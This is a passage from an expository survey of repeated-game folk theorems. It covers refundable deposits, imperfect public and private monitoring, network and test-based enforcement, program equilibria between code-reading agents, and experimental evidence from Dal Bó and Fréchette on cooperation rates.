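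She can get exactly 2. She plays U and D with equal probability, and every newcomer plays L. Whenever she plays U, a public random draw ends the arrangement with probability (1 − δ)/δ, or about 1 in 99 when δ is 0.99. If it ends, she plays D and the newcomers play R for ever, which is a stage-game equilibrium that gives her 0. This risk exactly cancels the extra 2 she gets from U, so she is willing to randomise.

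When all the players are long-lived, they need to adjust payoffs in this way only after someone has deviated, so the adjustments don't lower equilibrium payoffs. Here she has to randomise in every ordinary round to keep the newcomers playing L, so the adjustments do lower her payoff. Greater patience makes the penalties rarer but doesn't reduce her average loss from them. She can get 3 only if she doesn't discount at all and cares solely about her long-run average.

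### Paying a deposit

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) creates a threat in finite games by letting players put money at risk. After each round, each player may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary, who returns the money after the last round. The first player to depart from the agreement, or to skip a deposit, loses everything she has paid in. The others get their deposits back, and from then on everyone plays the stage-game equilibrium that is worst for that player.

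Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma are enough to show how this works. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that both suspects plan to stay quiet throughout. Each deposits 0.2 after round 1 and 0.8 after round 2, and gets 1 back at the end. These are the values of following the plan from each round on, and of finking in that round:

| | Stay quiet and pay the deposits | Fink now |
|---|---|---|
| From round 1 | 5.31 | 4.71 |
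| From round 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| In round 3 | 3 | 3 |

Neither suspect gains by finking, even in the last round. Paying each deposit is also worthwhile, because a suspect who withholds it gets only 1 in every later round. The deposits cost each suspect 0.11 in present value, because the money is returned later than it is paid.

The total deposit must be at least 1 here, because that is what a suspect can gain by finking in the last round. Salizzoni and colleagues show that this minimum does not depend on the players' patience or the length of the game. For most of the Prisoner's Dilemmas they take from earlier research, two or three rounds are enough. The deposits cannot help if the players are too impatient to cooperate even in an endless game.

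In longer games, the players can build up a large stake through small deposits. At δ = 0.9, depositing 0.01 in every round never costs a player more than 0.1 in present value, but after 500 rounds the player has 5 to lose. Salizzoni and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem for finite games. The players do not have to commit to anything in advance, but the intermediary must see what they do, keep the money safe and stick to the refund rule. Firms in an illegal cartel, for example, might struggle to find such an intermediary.

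The floor in this theorem is each player's worst stage-game equilibrium payoff, which can be higher than the player's minmax payoff. The theorem, like Friedman's, therefore does not cover the agreement that gives the leader $18 and the follower $9. The follower would rather lose its deposit and go back to earning $16 a round, unless few rounds remained and the deposit was large.

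## What if players cannot see what the others did?

Nearly every threat so far has depended on the players finding out who broke the agreement, but often they can't. Firms that secretly choose how much to produce may see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, calls this kind of signal *public* because every player sees it. If each firm instead sets its own price and sees only its own sales, the signals are *private*, and one firm may have a bad month while another has a good one. In both cases, a bad signal may come from cheating or bad luck, but players with public signals at least agree on what they have seen.

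### Punishing bad luck

In Wolitzky's example, two partners each choose whether to work or shirk:

| | Work | Shirk |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Shirk | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are expected payoffs. Neither partner sees the other's effort, but after each period both learn whether their project went well. Suppose it goes well with probability 0.9 if both work and 0.6 if only one does. A partner's actual payoff depends only on her own effort and the project's result, so she learns nothing more from it about the other's effort. Each partner's minmax payoff is 0, which is also what both get in the only equilibrium of a single period.

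The partners could both work until the first bad result and then shirk for ever. But bad results happen even when both work, so cooperation lasts ten periods on average, however patient they are. Their average payoff is 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.9δ), which falls from 1.05 at δ = 0.9 to 0.18 at δ = 0.99 because more patient partners give more weight to the endless punishment.

They do better if a public random draw sometimes lets a bad result pass. The draw has to end cooperation just often enough to deter shirking, which means with probability 0.22 at δ = 0.9 and 0.02 at δ = 0.99. But the average payoff is 5/3 in both cases. Shirking gains 1 today and raises the chance of a bad result by 0.3, so each bad result must cost a partner 1/0.3, or 3.33, in today's terms. When both work, one period in ten still goes badly, so they lose 0.33 per period on average. More patience makes punishments rarer but more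 costly. If the project goes well with probability p when both work and q when one shirks, the highest payoff is

2 − (1 − p)/(p − q)

at every δ high enough to sustain any work at all, here 2/3. This is the limit for equilibria in which both partners always act alike.

Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, found a partnership in which equilibria of every kind fall short. Each partner chooses an effort a of zero or more. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, up to 1, and each partner gets 1 if it succeeds and pays a cost that we can set at 2.8a². Three levels of effort matter:

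| Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18, the equilibrium of a single round | 36% | 0.268 |
| 0.36, the best for both | 71% | 0.357 |
| 0.50, the best repeated-game equilibrium | 100% | 0.300 |

In the repeated game, no equilibrium gives the partners more than 0.30 on average between them, at any discount factor δ below 1. They can reach 0.30 if δ is at least about 0.982, by overworking so much that the project cannot fail. A failure would then prove that somebody had shirked, and they would play the one-round equilibrium forever after. The partners are therefore never punished when nobody has shirked.

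Dividing the payoffs unequally does not help, because every efficient profile that gives neither partner less than 0 averages at least 0.301. But partners who don't discount at all can reach 0.357 each. Extremely patient players therefore do noticeably worse than players who care only about their long-run averages.

### Moving payoffs instead of destroying them

Radner and colleagues attribute the waste to both partners' efforts being hidden. If only an employee's effort is hidden, the employer can gain whatever the employee loses after a bad result, so the punishment wastes nothing. Two partners with one shared result cannot do this, because if she compensates him whenever the project goes badly, she has more reason to work but he has less.

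Suppose that each partner has her own part of the project, and both see how each part went. A part goes well with probability 0.9 if its owner works and 0.6 if she shirks. In Wolitzky's solution, with payoffs in dollars, a partner whose part goes badly pays the other $3.33. Shirking gains her 1 but raises her expected payment by 0.3 × 3.33 = 1, so she has no reason to shirk. Each partner pays and receives an average of 33 cents a period, so each gets exactly 2 on average. If either refuses to pay, both shirk forever, which makes paying worthwhile when δ is at least 0.625.

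Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that patient players can use future payoffs instead of the money. After her part goes badly, the partners follow a plan that is slightly better for him and slightly worse for her.

They can't shift future payoffs between them one for one around (2, 2), because giving him 1 more means giving her 3 less. So they aim lower, say at (1.9, 1.9), and keep all future payoffs inside a set with a smoothly curved edge. If both work today and get 2, their later payoffs need to average only 1.899 at δ = 0.99, which leaves a little slack. Without that slack, shifting payoffs from one partner to the other would take them outside the set by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. When δ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the shift needed to deter shirking becomes ten times smaller, because a lasting change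 in payoffs has more weight. The slack also becomes ten times smaller, but the overshoot becomes a hundred times smaller, so the slack is larger than the overshoot if the partners are patient enough.

The set then resembles Dasgupta and Ghosh's self-accessible sets. From any profile in it, the players can choose actions today and, for each signal they might see, a profile in the same set. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti called such sets *self-generating* and proved that they contain only equilibrium payoffs.

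### What the signals must reveal

The signals must meet two conditions, which Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, states in terms of the rows of a matrix Πᵢ for each player i. Let π(y | a) be the probability of signal y when the players take actions a. Then Πᵢ contains the signal probabilities given the other players' actions, with a row for each of player i's actions and a column for each signal.

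- *Individual full rank*: rank Πᵢ = |Aᵢ|, where |Aᵢ| is the number of her actions. No action of hers produces the same signal probabilities as another action or a mixture of others.
- *Pairwise full rank*: if we stack Πᵢ on top of Πⱼ, the combined matrix has rank |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1. The signals can then tell a deviation by i from a deviation by j. The rank cannot be higher, because both matrices describe what happens when neither deviates.

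These are the signal probabilities in the two partnerships:

| | One shared result: good, bad | Two results (hers, his): good–good, good–bad, bad–good, bad–bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 |
| She shirks | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.54, 0.06, 0.36, 0.04 |
| He shirks | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.54, 0.36, 0.06, 0.04 |

Each partner has two actions, so pairwise full rank requires a rank of 3. A shared result with two outcomes gives a rank of at most 2, whatever its probabilities. With separate results, the rank is 3.

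The theorem applies if individual full rank holds whatever actions the others take, every pair of players has pairwise full rank at some list of strategies, and the feasible set satisfies full dimensionality. Then, for any closed set of payoff profiles strictly inside the region that is feasible and above the *minmax* payoffs, when δ is close enough to 1, every profile in the set is the payoff of a *perfect public equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, the players' strategies depend only on the public signals and form a Nash equilibrium after every history of signals. Wolitzky shows that full dimensionality and pairwise full rank at the efficient action profiles are enough for payoffs above those of a *stage-game equilibrium*.

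Games with few signals and many actions fail these conditions, but a weaker one, *pairwise identifiability*, can replace pairwise full rank. It requires the rank of the stacked matrix to equal rank Πᵢ + rank Πⱼ − 1, even if neither Πᵢ nor Πⱼ has full rank. Songzi Du found a mistake in the original proof of a lemma that uses this condition, and an *Erratum* to the 1994 paper supplies a correct proof.

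The theorem covers payoffs close to (2, 2) but not (2, 2) itself. Levin argues that the partners could average exactly (2, 2) only if both worked in every period, whatever the signals, but each would shirk if bad signals had no consequences. The side payments avoided this problem because money can move payoffs outside the feasible set.

Since the transfers depend on the discount factor δ, one might want strategies that remain an equilibrium at every high enough δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* extends its folk theorem for such strategies to public signals, but only if each player's actions produce a separate, independent signal, individual full rank holds, and a public randomisation device is available.

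### More patience with less information

The theorem keeps the signals fixed while δ approaches 1. But δ may be close to 1 because the players act more often, and then they also learn less in each period. Wolitzky illustrates this with 1991 results by Abreu, Paul Milgrom and Pearce. Suppose the partners' machine breaks down once a year on average if both work and four times a year otherwise. As the periods get shorter, the best payoff from acting alike approaches 5/3. Now suppose that work instead produces discoveries, four a year on average if both work and one a year otherwise. Once the periods are short enough, no equilibrium in which the partners act alike gives them more than 0. Most periods pass without a discovery whether or not anyone shirks, so a period without one is hardly evidence of shirking. And if the partners already expect the best payoff available to them, they can't reward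 a discovery either.

In Wolitzky's *Topics in Repeated Games* (2024), a lecture on research since the 1990s, a bound that he proved with Takuo Sugaya makes the trade-off general. In any Nash equilibrium, with public or private signals,

gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoffs ].

The detectability of a deviation is the sum over all signals of the squared change in each signal's probability divided by its original probability. For the partners' shared result, it is 0.3²/0.9 + 0.3²/0.1 = 1. Both the detectability and the gain are averages over the whole course of play. If detectability falls much faster than 1 − δ, patience cannot make up for the lost information.

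### When players see different things

Private signals raise a new problem, which Wolitzky explains with a two-period example. In the first period, the partners each choose whether to work or shirk. In the second, they each choose G or B, and get 3 each if both choose G, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If they could see each other's effort, both would work and then choose G, because shirking by either would lead both to choose B.

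Suppose instead that each partner gets a private signal of the other's effort, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If she sees a bad signal, she concludes that it was wrong, because he was supposed to work. He has probably seen a good signal about her and will choose G, so she does better to choose G too. But if she ignores bad signals, he can shirk and gain 1 without losing anything later. Wolitzky shows that in every strict equilibrium, where each player has a single best choice, both partners shirk. This is true however rare the errors are, as long as they happen. If both partners almost always get the same errors, the plan works again, because someone who sees a bad signal can expect the other to have seen it too.

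One way out is to make what the other player saw irrelevant. In a *belief-free* equilibrium, each player is indifferent between her actions whatever the other has observed. Take the endless partnership game with the same private signals and δ = 0.9. Each partner is always either cooperating or punishing:

1. A cooperating partner works. After a signal that the other shirked, he starts punishing with probability 0.057.
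2. A punishing partner shirks. After a signal that the other worked, he goes back to cooperating with probability 0.057.

Working and shirking are both worth 1.99 to her if her partner is cooperating, and both worth 0.01 if he is punishing. She therefore has no reason to work out what he has seen or to depart from her part of the plan.

However, the loss of 0.01 comes from the same formula as before, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. If the signals were as poor as the shared project result, each partner would again lose 0.33. Players can reduce this loss by reviewing many periods at once, as Radner did in 1985. Suppose he counts the bad signals about her over 10,000 periods. If she works throughout, he expects 1,000, give or take about 30. He could forgive the first 910 and let each further one lower her payoff by 3.33, by raising the probability that he punishes her in the next review phase. She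 then loses about 90 × 3.33 = 300 over the phase, or 0.03 per period. Shirking in any one period still raises her expected loss by almost exactly 1, because the count will almost certainly pass 910.

This requires that she cannot guess the count. If their signals are correlated, her own signals help her estimate it, and she may shirk if she thinks it is low. In games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players must also coordinate on whom to punish and how. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, solves these problems by using long review phases and having players pass messages through their actions. The theorem has the minmax payoff as its floor and covers two players and *generic* signal structures, meaning all but exceptional ones, provided that each player has enough different signals. The players need neither conversation nor a public random draw.

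Sugaya's 2011 working paper, also called *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, covers any number of players, but it defines the floor by pure strategies, which can make the floor higher, as it does for the duenna. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) shows that individual full rank is enough to sustain payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium if players can send each other public messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

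Real players may not behave as belief-free equilibria require. An indifferent partner must still choose work or shirk with the right probabilities, in response to signals that make no difference to her. Wolitzky asks why she would do so if, on a given day, she even slightly preferred one action. Heller (2017) proves in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, so small changes in how potential opponents behave can upset them.

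### Seeing only the neighbours

In other games, players see some actions perfectly and others not at all. Michihiro Kandori studied a population whose members meet a random, anonymous partner each period to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone cooperates until they meet someone who defects, and then defects forever. One defection therefore spreads until nobody cooperates. This threat is enough to deter patient players from defecting first, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The threat may not be credible, though, because a player who has seen an early defection may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread.

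In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) studies players in a fixed network who see only their neighbours' actions. In each period, a player can send costless messages to any group of her neighbours, and everyone in the group receives the same message. The theorem requires the network to be *2-connected*, meaning it stays connected if any single player is removed. A ring of five players is 2-connected, but a line of five is not, because removing a player from the middle splits it.

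If the network is 2-connected and the set of feasible profiles above the minmax payoffs has full dimension, sufficiently patient players can sustain every profile in that set in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply after every history, given her beliefs about what she has not seen. Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala had already shown that the folk theorem fails for some payoffs if the network is not 2-connected.

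The condition matters because news of a deviation has to reach everyone who must help to punish it. On a line, a player in the middle could suppress the news or invent it, and might want to, because punishers receive a reward afterwards. In a ring, news travels in both directions, so one liar cannot stop it from reaching the others. Each message also carries a random number. A player who catches a neighbour lying reports the number attached to the false message, which nobody could guess without having received that message.

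The players allow (n − 3)(2n − 3) periods for the news to spread, where n is the length of the longest loop in the network. This is 14 periods for a ring of five and 119 for a ring of ten. During this time they carry on as before, so a deviator may profit for a long time, and the players need to be more patient. Punishments and rewards then follow much as in Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies.

### Testing for cheating

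Sometimes players see every action but not the probabilities with which it was chosen. Fudenberg and Maskin dealt with this problem for punishers by making them exactly indifferent between their actions. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) instead uses statistical tests, in games where the agreement itself requires players to randomise. Each player keeps testing whether the others' actions fit the agreed probabilities, and switches permanently to a punishment once the evidence against someone is strong enough. The paper compares this with anti-doping rules, under which sports authorities track an athlete's blood values over time and act when natural variation becomes an implausible explanation.

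One kind of test for whether a player is randomising as he should works like a bet. Suppose he should choose between two actions with equal probability, but earns more from one of them. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 whenever he takes the better-paid action and by 0.8 whenever he takes the other. If he randomises equally, the expected score stays at 1, and the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. The score reaches 100 in 26 periods if he always takes the better-paid action, and in roughly 230 if he takes it 60 per cent of the time.

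With tests of this type, sufficiently patient players can come close to any feasible, individually rational payoff profile in a Nash equilibrium, but only if a cheating player chooses actions with the same probabilities in every period. A cleverer cheat could track the score and take the action with the higher payoff only when the score was low.

Capitaine and colleagues' other method divides the game into blocks of fixed length and tests the frequencies at the end of each. It deters cheating of any kind and gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it does not limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole game. With a 1 per cent risk in each block, an honest player would have a 63 per cent chance of being punished within 100 blocks.

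Both results use a weaker definition of equilibrium, which lets players disregard histories that are very unlikely to occur. Capitaine and colleagues state the results for all individually rational payoffs, so the lower bound is the minmax payoff. Under the ordinary definition of subgame perfection, however, players would repeat one fixed punishment forever only if it were an equilibrium of the stage game. That requirement would raise the lower bound to the one in Friedman's theorem.

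## Can threats work in a game played only once?

Repetition helps players cooperate only because it lets them react to each other. A suspect who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once can't punish her partner in a later round, but she wouldn't need to if her choice could depend on his. Shops do something similar when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price, because rivals then know that undercutting them will win no customers.

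If both players commit to reacting to each other's actions, their commitments can conflict. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. The easiest way to avoid this problem is to make each player's choice depend on the other's plan rather than the other's action.

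### Programs that read each other

Suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the idea to a 1988 article by Howard and its further formalisation to Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. Tennenholtz starts from von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both suspects submit this program:

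1. If P1 = P2, then do (1, 0);
2. else do (0, 1);
3. stop.

P1 and P2 are the texts of the two programs. The first line compares the texts without running either program, and chooses Quiet with probability 1 if they are identical. The second line chooses Fink if they differ. The third line ends the program, which always finishes because it has no loops.

If both suspects submit this program, the texts match, both stay quiet, and each gets 2. If she submits anything else, the texts differ and his program finks. She then gets 1 if her program finks and 0 if it stays quiet, so she can't get more than her minmax payoff of 1. Unlike in the repeated game, patience doesn't matter, because his program punishes her in the same round and she never gets the 3 for finking while he stays quiet.

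The same method works in any finite game. The common program contains an agreed strategy for each player and, for each player i, the strategies the others use to hold i to her minmax payoff. It compares the other programs with itself one by one. If player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing i. If all the texts match, it plays its agreed strategy. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria give exactly the individually rational payoff profiles that players can reach by randomising independently. These include profiles in which a player gets exactly her minmax payoff, which the Nash folk theorem doesn't guarantee.

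A deviator's program can read the punishers' programs, so it can compute the probabilities they will use but not the actions they will draw. The lowest payoff the punishers can force on the deviator is therefore the ordinary minmax payoff, which is 3/4 for the duenna.

### Sharing a lottery without a shared coin

Independent randomising limits what the players can achieve. Kalai and colleagues use this game:

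| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minmax payoff is 2. In a repeated game, two players could take turns relinquishing and average close to 5 each. If they play once and each independently relinquishes with probability p, each expects 2(1 − p)² + 10p(1 − p), which is at most 3.125, reached at p = 3/8. To expect 5 each, they need to randomise together so that exactly one of them relinquishes.

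For every finite two-player game, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitment devices, similar to programs, whose equilibria give every payoff profile that is individually rational and feasible in the sense of the repeated-game folk theorems. Commitment is voluntary, because a player can instead choose an ordinary action to which the other player's device cannot respond.

A player who does commit submits three things: a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The plan gives a probability for each outcome of the game. If the two plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to select an outcome. In the example, the plan might have her fight and him relinquish if the result is below 1/2, and the reverse otherwise. As long as he picks his number at random, every result is equally likely whatever number she picks, so she can't shift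 the odds in her favour. The same is true for him if she picks hers at random.

If the plans differ, each player takes a fallback action drawn from the strategy that holds the other to the minmax payoff. The devices can't respond to the other player's fallback, so a deviator can again respond only to its probabilities. The theorem therefore requires players to randomise privately when they choose their devices, but they need no outside coin and the devices don't randomise.

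Kalai and colleagues remark that the method extends to more players, who can also use the joint lottery to coordinate a punishment. This lowers the minimum payoff to the correlated minmax payoff, so the lovers could hold the duenna to 1/2.

### Responding to an action

In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026), each player commits to a *reaction function*, which gives her action for every combination of the others' actions. With two players and two actions each, a player has only four reaction functions: always stay quiet, always fink, copy the other, or do the opposite. The players could post these commitments as smart contracts, which are code on a blockchain that nobody can change. Another contract would hold deposits, find an outcome consistent with all the commitments, and carry it out.

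A set of commitments may have several consistent outcomes or none. If both suspects copy, mutual silence and mutual finking are both consistent. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges a set of commitments by the consistent outcome she likes best, and they require everyone to have the same favourite in equilibrium. They also assume that players prefer any outcome to having no consistent outcome. Copying is then an equilibrium that gives each suspect 2, since a suspect who switched to always finking would get 1.

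In a two-player game, an outcome can be produced by an equilibrium exactly when it gives each player at least her maximin payoff in pure strategies, which is the most she can guarantee with a single definite action. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, had already proved essentially the same result. To sustain an outcome, each player promises to take the agreed action if the other does, and otherwise to do whatever is worst for the other. A player who breaks the agreement gets the worst payoff that her new action allows, which is at most her maximin payoff. Conversely, a player who would get less than her maximin payoff could do better by committing to her maximin action regardless of what the other does.

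The floor is the maximin payoff because the punisher answers an action that the victim has already fixed. In a repeated game or a program equilibrium, the punisher settles on his probabilities first and the victim replies to them. Take again the player in Osborne's game who gets 6 or 0 from T and 3 or 6 from B, depending on whether her opponent plays L or R:

| How he punishes her | Lowest payoff to which he can hold her |
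|---|---|
| He sees her row, then picks a column | 3 |
| He fixes his probabilities, then she replies | 4 |
| He fixes a single column, then she replies | 6 |

In the full game, the commitments can therefore sustain B and L, with payoffs of 3 for her and 2 for him. In Matching Pennies, where a player who must show her coin first can always be beaten, every outcome is possible in equilibrium.

With more players, an equilibrium can even leave someone with less than her maximin payoff. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that an equilibrium can support any outcome if there are at least four players, or three with at least three actions each. They choose the reaction functions so that, at every other outcome, at least two players are committed to actions other than the ones they take there. No player can then make another outcome consistent by changing her commitment alone. She can only keep the original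 outcome or leave no consistent outcome, so she cannot gain even if she gets less than her maximin payoff. The result depends on the assumption that ending with no consistent outcome is worse than any other result, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard call the construction highly artificial.

### Threats that hurt the person who makes them

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, finking is the best reply to a partner whose program doesn't match, so a player loses nothing by carrying out the threat. Some other threats hurt the player who carries them out. The two firms that each produce 3 units and earn $18 could each submit a program that produces 12 units if the other's text differs from its own. If one firm submitted a different program and produced 5 units, the price would fall to zero and the other firm would lose $36.

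In a repeated game, subgame perfection requires that the firm would still want to carry out its threat when the time came. Here the firm has already given up that choice, so the threat works as long as the commitment is binding. If the firm could rewrite its program after reading its rival's, it would produce the quantity that was best for itself, and the threat would not deter the rival.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard respond by looking for *safe* reaction functions, which never leave a player with less than her maximin payoff, whatever the others do. The threat to produce 12 units isn't safe, because carrying it out can lose money, while a firm can guarantee itself 0 by producing nothing. A firm could instead commit to producing 3 units if its rival does, and otherwise to bringing total output up to 12. At that output the price equals the cost of $3 a unit, so both firms earn nothing. If both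 make this commitment, neither gains by departing from 3 units, and each earns $18 without risking a loss.

A safe threat can still hurt the player who makes it, though only to a limited extent. Once the rival had produced 5 units, the firm could earn $12 by producing 4, but the commitment would make it produce 7 and earn nothing. Some games also have no equilibrium in safe reaction functions, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard give a two-player example.

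### Programs that don't have to match

Tennenholtz's equilibrium is fragile because many programs with different text do the same thing. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one of two identical programs makes the other defect, although the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two suspects who both want to cooperate would then each get 1. Reaction functions avoid this problem because they respond only to actions.

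Programs can also look for a proof of what the other program will do, as in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

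A result in logic called Löb's theorem explains why two copies of DupocBot cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other does. If a formal system can prove that a certain statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If a proof existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so it can also prove that both cooperate. The argument needs extra care when the length of proofs is limited, but Critch and colleagues showed that it works if the limit is large enough.

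DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program does too, so small differences in the code no longer matter and nobody can exploit it. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that only has to run the other player's program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would play against it, and copies the move. When two copies meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on, until one of them cooperates immediately and all the others copy it. At ε = 0.1, this chain is ten programs long on average, including the first.

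If she submits this program and he submits one that always finks, her program finks 90 per cent of the time, so he expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, less than the 2 he would get by submitting her program. In general he expects 3 − 2(1 − ε), the same as his average payoff from always finking against tit-for-tat with a discount factor δ of 1 − ε. The program is therefore an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2, just as tit-for-tat is if δ is at least 1/2. Oesterheld makes the same comparison and shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single play.

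The three-player case is harder because, if each program runs both of the others, every run can start two more. At ε = 0.1, the chance that the process ever finishes is then at most 1 in 9. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to work out which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in, and then runs the others as they would play in earlier rounds. The programs can then sustain every feasible, strictly individually rational payoff profile.

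Threats can't work in a game played only once unless the players' programs share random numbers. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A pirate who tries to run off with more gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. The other two programs can each detect this at most three-quarters of the time, independently, so both hire a lawyer in only 9 cases out of 16. The first pirate then expects 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. The other pirates could respond by defecting instead, but the first would still get about 10.66. They can't punish the first pirate effectively because they can't coordinate.

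All these threats also require the players to see enough of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a belief about which program the opponent has submitted. If that belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action, and the suspects again face the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain.

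## Do the theorems predict what players do?

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two patient suspects can stay quiet for ever, fink for ever, or follow a plan in which one exploits the other. All of these are equilibria, so knowing that the suspects will play an equilibrium hardly helps predict what they will do. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes game theorists who have made this complaint. Jean Tirole called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin remarked in 1993 that the theory "does not make sharp predictions".

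### Sixty-eight rounds of anything

Most folk theorems describe average payoffs over an endless game, which nobody observes. An observer sees only what the players do over a limited number of rounds. Rasmusen's *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (1992) proves that if the players are patient enough, any actions over a finite number of rounds can be the start of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The theorem requires either full dimensionality or a repeated game with one equilibrium that is better for each player than some other equilibrium.

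The players follow the chosen pattern for T rounds and then switch to a good equilibrium. If anyone departs from the pattern, they switch to a bad one at once. For the suspects, the good equilibrium can be permanent silence and the bad one permanent finking. The hardest pattern to sustain is one in which she stays quiet and he finks in all T rounds. She then averages 2δᵀ, and she would average 1 if she finked from the start, so she keeps to the pattern if δᵀ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.99 this is true for up to 68 rounds, so nothing the suspects did in 68 rounds could rule out a subgame-perfect equilibrium. She gets less than her minmax payoff in each of those rounds, although her average over the whole game is above it.

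Rasmusen concludes that some models of repeated games are empty because they have no observable implications. Someone who uses such a model has to explain why players would choose the favored equilibrium over the many others.

However, the theorem assumes that players are as patient as the pattern requires. A fixed discount factor limits which patterns they can sustain. Below δ = 1/2, the suspects can sustain only finking, and this threshold changes with their payoffs by an amount that can be calculated. Folk theorems and their thresholds therefore show which agreements could be self-enforcing. Predicting which agreement people will reach also requires assumptions about what they expect of each other. Experiments can test the thresholds and suggest what those assumptions should be.

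### Learning to cooperate

Experimenters create a game without a known end by using a computer to continue it after each round with a fixed *continuation probability*, which acts as the discount factor δ. Subjects earn money in every round, and when a game ends they start another, usually with a new partner. The two actions are usually called cooperate (staying quiet) and defect (finking).

In early experiments people played just one repeated game under each set of conditions, and the continuation probability had little effect. When Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised it from 0.105 to 0.895 in 1978, the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 later papers, in which 2,415 subjects played many games in a row. From these data they estimated how often people facing Roth and Murnighan's payoffs would cooperate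 in the first round:

| Continuation probability | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The difference between the shortest and longest games grows from 13 percentage points to 61 as people gain experience. Almost three-quarters of the subjects come from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, but the main results also hold in the other papers.

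To compare games with different payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale them so that mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. Let g be the extra payoff from defecting against someone who cooperates, and ℓ the loss from cooperating with someone who defects. The suspects' payoffs give g = ℓ = 1. The patience formula for permanent punishment becomes δ ≥ g/(1 + g). These are the shares of subjects who cooperated in the first round:

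| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |

When cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, most people learn to stop cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already found this in an experiment reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. But when cooperation can be an equilibrium, only about half of subjects start by cooperating, and experience barely changes the average cooperation rate. These results give little support to the assumption, often made by economists, that firms able to sustain a high price through repeated play will do so.

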